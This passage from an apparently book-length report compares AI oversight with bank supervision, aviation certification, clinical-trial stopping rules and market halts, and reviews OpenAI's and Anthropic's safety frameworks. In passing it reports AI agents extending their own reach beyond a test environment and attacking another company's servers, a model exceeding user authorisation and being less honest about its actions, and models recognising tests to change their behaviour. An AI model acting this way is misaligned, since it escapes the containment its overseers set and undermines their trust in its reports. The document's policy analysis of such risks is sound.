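Supervision of large banks is less constant than the comparison with embedded evaluators might suggest. The Federal Reserve describes "continuous monitoring" as meetings with managers and reviews of internal risk reports, which may be weekly, monthly or quarterly. Its staff also carry out planned examinations, and in some they ask several banks the same questions to compare the answers.

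Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that funding for the supervisors comes from the state or from a levy. Banks pay the levy, but they cannot withhold it when they dislike a finding.

Supervisors usually begin with spoken or written advice. For more serious weaknesses, they issue a formal finding, called a "matter requiring attention" or, if urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". They also grade each bank. If a large bank gets a deficient grade for its capital, its liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it) or its governance, the Federal Reserve by default takes informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding that sets out problems for the bank to fix.

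Formal orders come next. In the most severe cases, a supervisor can freeze a product, block a dividend, require a bank to raise capital or withdraw its licence. Supervisors very rarely go that far, but the milder steps depend on the possibility, because a bank that never expects an order has little reason to act quickly on a warning.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology and life-science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money they were raising from investors, much of which the bank put into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value and customers began withdrawing deposits. Most deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank.

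The Federal Reserve reviewed its supervision of SVB in April 2023 and concluded that its staff had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. When California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March 2023, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Fifteen had been open for more than a year, including 5 of the 12 that called for immediate attention.

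The supervisors were a little less perceptive than the number of findings suggests. About a dozen findings concerned computer systems and data security, which did not cause the bank's failure. Only one directly concerned interest-rate risk. Examiners had noted weaknesses there in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but passed them on as advice, and they issued the formal finding less than four months before the bank failed.

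| Date | What supervisors found or did | Days before closure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity | 493 |
| 31 May 2022 | Issued findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | 283 |
| 17 August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 | 205 |
| 15 November 2022 | Issued the finding on interest-rate risk | 115 |
| 1 December 2022 | Warned senior officials that liquidity was the greatest exposure in a recession | 99 |
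| 14 February 2023 | Briefed the Federal Reserve's Board on SVB's "significant safety and soundness risks" | 24 |

If the liquidity findings count as the first sign, the supervisors had about 16 months. Unlike OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident, they spent most of that time deciding what to do rather than working out what was wrong.

In the autumn of 2021 the supervisory team considered grading the bank's governance as deficient. Officials decided they did not yet have enough support, because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. They issued the deficient grade 288 days after the liquidity findings. They then worked on a memorandum of understanding, but it was still a draft when the bank failed.

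The Federal Reserve found several reasons for this pace. The memorandum had to pass through staff at the San Francisco branch that supervised SVB, supervisors and lawyers at the Board in Washington, and the California regulator. They also delayed it while they considered whether upcoming examinations might add to it. Staff described pressure in the preceding years to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a different memorandum about information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. SVB may have taken later warnings less seriously as a result.

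SVB also had too few supervisors for much of the period. The hours they spent on scheduled work at the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while it was growing rapidly. The team expanded only after SVB crossed the size threshold for closer supervision, and its members then needed time to learn about a bank already in difficulty.

Meanwhile the bank made its measurements look better. When its models showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the models' assumptions about how long deposits would stay. When the bank failed its internal liquidity tests, they switched to less conservative tests. A director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

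On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, together about 85% of the bank's deposits. In 2008, Wachovia lost about $10 billion of deposits over 8 days and Washington Mutual $19 billion over 16 days, or roughly $1.2 billion a day each. SVB lost deposits more than 30 times as fast, so a supervisor who waited for the run to begin would have had about a day to respond.

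A prompt memorandum might not have saved the bank. In late 2021 SVB could still have reduced its exposure to rising interest rates fairly cheaply. By late 2022 its securities had lost much of their value, and selling them would have made the loss real. When the bank did sell, the run began the next day. The chance to fix the problem cheaply therefore probably ended some months before March 2023, though nobody can say exactly when.

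### Credit Suisse and the hardest power to use

Credit Suisse failed the same month, under a supervisor with broader experience of very large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had raised concerns about the bank for years and had used many of its powers. It never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend.

FINMA said afterwards that its powers needed strengthening. It had an interest in saying so just after a bank had failed, but it may still be right. Taking away a large bank's licence could set off the panic that supervision is meant to prevent, so a supervisor's strongest power is also the riskiest to use. If the next strongest power only annoys the management, the supervisor has few options that are both safe and effective. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw the simpler lesson that a regulator must use its powers as well as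 hold them. The Swiss case seems to support both lessons, but it doesn't show how much weak powers and the failure to use them each contributed.

AI supervisors could justify a short halt on weaker evidence than bank supervisors would need to close a bank, because a developer can pause a training run and resume it later, as OpenAI did in August 2026. The company loses money and perhaps its lead during a pause, but the pause doesn't destroy it.

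### When the manufacturer checks its own aircraft

People often suggest aviation as a model for AI, and the UN panel considered aviation's incident reporting and independent scrutiny. But in one well-known aviation case, the regulator left too much of the checking to the company.

US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate parts of an aircraft's certification to employees of the manufacturer. The FAA did this with Boeing's 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. One of the planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The FAA grounded the plane only after the second crash.

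Regulators have good reasons to delegate checks to the manufacturer. It has the data, the test equipment and many of the people who understand the design, and a regulator that repeated every test would need a similar workforce. These reasons also apply to AI, and will probably grow stronger as models get harder to test. METR already relied partly on OpenAI's own test scores when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol. But the manufacturer also has a deadline and competitors, so when its employees do the checking, the regulator may not learn of a problem that would delay the product.

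NASA uses a stricter arrangement for software whose failure could endanger astronauts. A separate team with its own managers and budget checks the software. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an AI supervisor needs the same technical, managerial and financial independence.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

They argue that Anthropic's promise of employee-like access leaves out what makes bank supervision work: independent pay, a known next step after each warning, and authority at the top to act.

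Their proposal is to put a supervisory team inside each frontier developer and pay for it from a pooled fund. All the participating companies would contribute, and an independent body would administer the money. A team member with a concern would go to a named senior person in the company, then to its board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could stop three kinds of action:

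- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox

The company could not fire the person who holds this authority, and it would publish a list of who holds each power and who can override them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest checking whether such a supervisor is independent by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension.

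The time limits address the main problem at SVB. Suppose the named executive has one day to respond, the board three and the independent body three, so a concern reaches a decision within seven days. If a supervisor had heard about the agents' message board on 27 June 2026, 14 days before the first leak from Hugging Face, the decision would have come a week before the leak even if everyone had taken the full time allowed.

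However, an official who lacks evidence, or who fears criticism for stopping a valuable run, can meet a deadline by deciding to do nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing the supervisor's decisions not to act as well as the halts. They would also allow a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, with a fast appeal for the company. These rules seem well suited to countering the habits that delayed action on SVB, though nobody has tried them on an AI company.

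The independent body does not exist yet, and the supervisor's authority would initially come from a contract. One precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that settled payments among its members before the United States had a central bank. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it and published the results, and it could suspend or expel a bank that failed.

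Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank needed the other members to settle its payments. An AI company that withdrew from a supervision contract would lose nothing comparable. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, but these groups also profit from AI companies' growth. The researchers concede that a contract will bind only willing companies, and that lasting oversight will need legislation. They would have the stops take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign is not penalised.

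### How far the comparison holds

A nuclear inspector can compare the result of a pump test with a written requirement, and a bank supervisor can compare a bank's liquid assets with a required ratio. An AI evaluator has no agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough. In Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, the proposed remedy is to borrow from the capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Banks with riskier assets must hold more capital, and developers with riskier models would have to adopt stronger safeguards. One of the measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model m could do:

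ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk. C is the computing power used to train the model, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach into other systems. A and R are each on a scale from 0 to 1. If a company connects a model to more systems and R rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the score quadruples, so the company must add testing or isolate the model more strictly.

The Hugging Face attack shows a weakness in this measure. OpenAI meant its test environment to be closed, so an official would have given the agents an R near zero just before they reached another company's servers. Mehta anticipates part of this problem by setting a minimum R for capable models and recalculating whenever their reach changes. But in July the agents extended their own reach, and for days nobody at OpenAI knew how far they had extended it.

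Established standards can mislead too. SVB's funding looked fairly stable by one common measure, the ratio of core deposits to total assets. But the ratio did not show that most of the deposits were in large, uninsured accounts whose owners might all withdraw their money at once. A new AI measure would probably have similar blind spots, and developers would have the same incentive as SVB's managers to adjust the assumptions.

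The difference in speed between AI and banks or reactors is smaller than it first appears, because a bank can also fail quickly. SVB weakened over more than a year, and then in two days its depositors withdrew, or were expected to withdraw, most of their money. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for two months before the three-day attack. In both cases, outsiders could realistically have intervened only during the long build-up. AI supervisors would have a shorter build-up, and 16 months of gathering evidence would cover several generations of models.

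Surprise inspections are also harder to carry out on a model. The nuclear rule against announcing an inspector's arrival stops employees from tidying up beforehand, but a model that can recognise a test can adjust its behaviour without being warned.

The lack of legal authority is easier to fix. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts nuclear inspectors, who can observe a plant while it operates, with AI regulators, who cannot independently find out which systems a company uses internally or what those systems can do. Mehta considers the export-control bureau and the government's AI testing centre the US agencies best placed to receive reports of AI incidents, but he notes that neither can take enforcement action or require companies to submit reports.

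Legislators could grant such powers without waiting for better tests or a theory of alignment, but they would still need to find enough inspectors. The NRC needs about 150 people for an industry whose machines change slowly, and in 1997 it struggled to fill its vacancies.

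## Stopping rules in clinical trials, stock markets and AI companies

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had about 16 months to act and spent most of them deciding what to do. With a stopping rule, people decide in advance what quantity to watch, what limit to set and what to do when the quantity passes it. After that, somebody only has to read the number and act. An institution can then respond even before anyone understands the problem, because the rule applies whatever the cause.

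Setting stopping rules early also means setting them before anyone has much to lose. A scientist ten years into a study, or an executive a week from a launch, has reason to interpret an ambiguous result favorably. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that stock exchanges set their rules for halting trading while everyone is calm, so nobody has to decide during a panic.

The people who write a stopping rule know less than those who later have to follow it. A limit set in the wrong place may interrupt something harmless or let real harm continue. Anyone who finds the limit inconvenient will also be tempted to move it. Medical researchers and stock exchanges have dealt with these problems for decades, whereas AI companies began writing such rules in 2023.

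### Interim looks at a clinical trial

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, then wait for results, often for years. If the treatment is harmful, continuing the trial hurts more people, but stopping because of a run of bad luck may deprive patients of a useful treatment.

The people running the trial are badly placed to judge this because they usually hope for a particular result, and knowing the results so far could affect which patients they enrol. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians, who see the results for each treatment group while the researchers and patients do not. At agreed points the committee examines the data collected so far, in what is called an interim analysis, and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor makes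 the final decision.

Repeated looks create a statistical problem. Researchers often compare two groups with a test statistic, z, which is the difference between the groups divided by the size of difference that chance would typically produce. If the treatment does nothing, z still lands beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally accept that rate of false alarms. But a committee that looks five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as z passes 1.96 will raise a false alarm in about 14% of such trials. With ten looks the figure is about 19%. (Five entirely separate tests would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The rate is lower here because each look includes the data from the looks before it.)

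In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published limits that keep the total at 5%. With K equally spaced looks, the committee stops at look k if z, in either direction, is larger than

C × √(K/k)

For five looks, C is 2.04, which gives these limits:

| Look | Share of the data collected | Limit for z | Chance of passing it at this look if the treatment does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
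| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

At the first look, the committee would stop the trial only for a difference that chance alone would produce about once in 200,000 trials. By the last look, the limit is close to the usual 1.96, so the earlier looks make the final test only slightly stricter.

The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial of the 1960s and 1970s, shows why committees are cautious early on. It tested several treatments in men who had survived a heart attack, including clofibrate, a cholesterol drug. In the early years, z passed the conventional limit several times in the drug's favour. The monitoring committee kept the trial going, and by the end about a quarter of the men had died in both the clofibrate and placebo groups. If the committee had stopped at the first promising result, doctors might have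 prescribed a drug that did not save lives.

### The hormone trial of 2002

The Women's Health Initiative, a US government research programme, tested a combination of oestrogen and progestin in 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. Many doctors were prescribing these hormones after the menopause because they thought this protected the heart. The researchers expected that benefit but worried about breast cancer, so they planned to require less evidence to stop the trial for harm than for benefit. They also set up a global index, which counted each woman's first serious event from a list that included heart disease, stroke, breast cancer and hip fracture. The trial's monitoring committee would consider stopping if breast cancer passed its limit and the index also suggested harm.

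By autumn 1999 the committee had noticed small but consistent signs of heart and circulatory harm, though none had passed a limit. The researchers told participants about the signs in 2000 and again in 2001, and the trial continued. At the tenth interim analysis, on 31 May 2002, the z-score for breast cancer was 3.19 in the direction of harm, above the limit of 2.32, and the index also supported a finding of harm. The committee recommended stopping the trial. The researchers announced the results on 9 July, 39 days later, and told the women to stop taking the pills.

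For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, the researchers estimated 8 more cases of invasive breast cancer than with placebo, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 7 more heart disease events. There were 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. On the global index, this came to 19 more women with a serious event. The trial had run for an average of 5.2 of its planned 8.5 years, and 8,506 women were in the hormone group. If the same rates had continued, the remaining 3.3 years would have meant

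8,506 × 3.3 × 19/10,000 ≈ 53

more women with a serious event, besides any harm to the many outside the trial who were taking the same pills.

The response delay was well over two and a half years, counted from the autumn of 1999. Almost all of that time was spent understanding the evidence, because the committee needed enough cases to tell a real effect from chance. The stopping rule let the committee decide quickly once it had enough evidence, but didn't shorten the wait for that evidence. AI evaluators have the same problem with rare behaviour. Apollo, for example, might need to read 105,000 transcripts to find one attempt at subversion.

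Committees also treat the limits as guidance. In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health stopped a companion trial of oestrogen alone, in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, because of an increase in strokes. No result had passed a stopping limit, and the committee's members disagreed about what to do. A rule agreed in advance can still leave room for judgement, if somebody has the authority to exercise that judgement.

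### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges need rules that work much faster. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment firm began an automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set its software to sell in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast-trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the software sold faster.

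In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, the price of the contracts fell by more than 5%. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then detected that the next trades could set off a cascade and paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

Many individual shares had no comparable pause and kept falling after the futures had started to recover. A few briefly traded at one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. The difference between the futures and the shares suggests that the pause helped, but the selling might have been about to end anyway, and one event is not enough evidence to tell.

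Nobody knew at 2:45 what was causing the fall. The two US market regulators took 147 days to publish their joint report, and prosecutors took five years to charge a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash through fake orders. The exchange could respond in seconds because its rule depended only on prices.

A five-second pause was enough because many of the traders were machines that their owners only had to adjust or restart. A pause that short would not have helped the engineers at OpenAI who needed weeks to work out what their agents' messages meant.

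### Market-wide halts

US exchanges have also had market-wide halts since 1988, after the crash of October 1987. In May 2010 the first of these applied only when the Dow Jones index fell by 10%. It fell by about 9%, so the halt never took effect. Regulators later approved tighter limits, which exchanges still use, based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
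|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the index passed the limit about a second after the market opened. The halt gave investors 15 minutes to read the news and find money before they traded again. The index still closed 12% down, though the market never reached the 13% limit. The halt was not meant to prevent a fall that investors had good reason to expect.

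China tried a similar rule in January 2016 and withdrew it within four trading days. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index passed both limits. On 7 January it reached 5% about 12 minutes after the market opened. When trading resumed, it reached 7% in a minute or two. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

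They said the halts had produced a magnet effect, in which traders who see a limit approaching rush to sell before trading stops. The two Chinese limits were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 for the first two in the United States, so after the first halt traders had a strong reason to sell quickly. The halts were probably not the main cause of the fall, though. Chinese shares were already under pressure, and on 11 January the index dropped by about 5% with no halts in force.

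Something similar could happen at AI companies. If a developer expects a limit on large training runs to take effect in March, it has a reason to start its run in February. A limit that only delays work may therefore cause some of it to start earlier.

### What an AI company measures

The nearest equivalent to a stopping rule at an AI company is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must have particular safeguards in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. The company tests its models during training and before and after release. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, work should stop until they are.

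A clinical trial stops after some participants have come to harm, whereas a capability threshold is meant to apply when a model is able to cause harm but hasn't yet done so. This makes a threshold more useful for preventing irreversible harm. But a model's abilities are much harder to observe than a death or a share price, and the company also has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

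*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out OpenAI's rules for two levels of capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well.

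In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that many of the gaps were avoidable.

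Vague wording caused a dispute in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI lacked the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at this level. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high hacking ability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Whichever reading was right, OpenAI decided what its rule meant after the model had reached the threshold.

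### OpenAI's decision on Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Over a few days in early August 2026, OpenAI's evaluations of its unreleased Astra model showed large gains. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

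OpenAI then kept testing. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared that the model met the Critical threshold.

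The wording "cannot rule out" means that OpenAI acted on suspicion. If it had waited for proof, work that did not meet the new requirements could have continued for another 26 days. It lost some research time but responded sooner. This is almost the reverse of what O'Brien and Fleming recommend, but it was reasonable because the company could resume the work later and might not have been able to reverse a serious attack.

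The pause delayed work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for secure environments on 18 August. It also estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring the threshold met. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give other defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could flag legitimate work by mistake and slow or stop it.

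OpenAI had judged for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. In one of its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra, so other layers of protection would have to catch it. OpenAI also gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets nearby. Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

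These results support the decision to release, but the framework had not specified the safeguards for a Critical model, so outsiders had no number to check 91.5% against. A trial committee, by contrast, has to compare z with a limit written down years earlier.

OpenAI applied a different kind of test when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later in September. Besides exceeding what users had authorised, the model was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. No published limit required the decision, which Altman described as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI still hoped to train future models from the same base.

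### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company pledged to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the matching safeguards in place in time.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. As with Astra, doubt was enough to trigger stricter safeguards. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had made that level's security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders.

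Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to study the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training. The company also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could provide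 some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by governments.

Critics answered that a promise to stop matters most when competitors are close, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he understood the change but worried about danger building gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could weaken their standards together.

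A condition that a developer must pause only if it is well ahead seems especially weak as a stopping rule. Only one company can be well ahead at a time, so even if every developer adopted the condition, at most one would have to pause at any given time. None would have to pause in a close race, and the race is usually close, given how quickly the lead changes.

Anthropic's argument still has some merit. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure gives governments false comfort, and they may plan better if they know that the company will not stop alone. The argument is weaker in assuming that any pause would make a company lose its influence. OpenAI held back training for weeks in August 2026 and still released its most capable model in early September. Companies can evidently pause briefly without losing their influence, although this is little evidence about a six-month pause,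 which is closer to what the old pledge might have required.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, after a halt in training and before the next release decision, OpenAI proposed a rule that would apply earlier than a test of a finished model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, although OpenAI described that as an "aspirational north star" for now.

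*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as normally supporting a decision to deploy a system. During training, however, the system keeps changing. A case written at the start of a run describes a model that will no longer exist a month later, so reviewers would have to revisit the case as training goes on. OpenAI admits that new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

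Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. After OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it could hardly argue that Astra's successors lacked the ability to hack. It has to rely on containment, which failed in July, or on alignment, which is harder to measure.

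IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the proposal would let several senior managers veto a run, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case and for any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at rocket launches, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch. A veto is easier to use than a vote because the person who objects does not have to persuade the others. At OpenAI, though, everyone with a veto would work for the company that wants the run to proceed.

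Some of the guidelines are stopping rules in a stricter sense. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is in a test and set thresholds that block further progress. This could keep reviewers from relying on a good test score from a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test.

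The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside and outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Thezvi doubted that the September proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

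OpenAI has also made shutdowns much faster. It can now stop models in its research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to have its own off switch. A full response could take just over an hour, including the half-hour allowed for raising an alert and the half-hour for ruling out a false alarm. The shutdown accounts for about 1% of that time, so speeding it up further would hardly help, whereas a rule that removed the need for the second half-hour would nearly halve the total.

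### Who measures and who can change the limit

The four arrangements differ most in how much the people under the rule control it:

| | Clinical trial | US market-wide halt | OpenAI's capability thresholds | Anthropic's policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Difference in outcomes between groups | Fall in the S&P 500 | Test results and expert judgement | The company's view of the risk and of its own lead |
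| Who measures it | Independent committee | Exchanges, using public prices | The company | The company |
| Who can change the rule | Sponsor, usually without seeing results by group | Exchanges, with the regulator's approval | The company | The company |
| When a reading is available | After months or years | Almost immediately | Days or weeks after testing begins | When the company assesses its models |

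In a well-run trial, the people who could change the limits have not seen the results that would tempt them to do so, whereas at an AI company they usually have. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described OpenAI rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. OpenAI was tightening its safeguards at the time, but it could have loosened them by the same process, as Anthropic did with its safeguards against insider theft. Stelling and colleagues ask companies to publish each change with its justification, since outsiders otherwise cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 of its policy, which is partly why people could dispute them.

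A developer that controls the measurements can also weaken a stopping rule less visibly, by testing new versions of a model until one passes. Suppose it tests up to five versions, all unsafe, and releases the first that passes. If each has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the results are independent, the chance that one is released is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This is the same problem as repeated looks at trial data, except that the error here favours release. As in trials, the developer can fix the number of attempts in advance or require a stronger result on each new attempt.

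Infrequent tests also mean that a model may be well past a threshold by the time anyone notices. If a measure of ability doubles every d months, tests come every s months and safeguards take a further r months to prepare, the company should set its alarm no higher than

2^(−(s + r)/d)

of the level that it considers dangerous. With a doubling time of four months, tests every two months and one month of preparation, the alarm belongs at about 60% of the dangerous level. Stelling and colleagues recommend such margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. The calculation assumes steady growth, so a sudden jump would need a larger margin.

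### A number that developers could watch during training

Share prices work well as a trigger because everyone can see them at once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested something comparable for AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

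Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, if the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and the perplexity is e^L when the logarithm is natural. Lower is better. Pachocki disclosed that on OpenAI's main test set L fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that it is now below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. These small steps accompanied a change from fluent conversation to advanced hacking and mathematics.

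A developer can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, long before anyone could test a finished model for dangerous abilities. A limit on perplexity could therefore stop a run partway through. Perplexity would also still measure progress in prediction if AI systems were doing most of the research.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* sets out several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also misses progress made after pretraining, since a model that learns to reason step by step becomes far more capable without any fall in its perplexity. A perplexity limit alone would therefore miss much of the progress from reinforcement learning, as did monitoring only the size of training runs.

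Setting the limit may be even harder. The hormone researchers could identify breast cancer and calculate how many extra cases would be convincing. Pachocki, however, says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Developers could agree to stop at 0.7 without knowing whether that was far too early or slightly too late.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist named no first limit and no date. He suggested a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as one example of progress that could justify going further. According to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal does not specify how to measure that progress or who would verify it. Altman endorsed the idea, and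 eight days later he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards for the industry in *People must remain in control of the future*.

Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. If they arrive that year, developers would have between six weeks and thirteen months from his proposal to agree on a limit before then.

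## Laws written while the technology changes

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because it had written the pledge itself. A company cannot change a law on its own, so a legal limit is harder to abandon under pressure. But laws are also subject to the pacing problem. The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented case, and its drafters tried to design the law to avoid this problem.

### From proposal to enforcement

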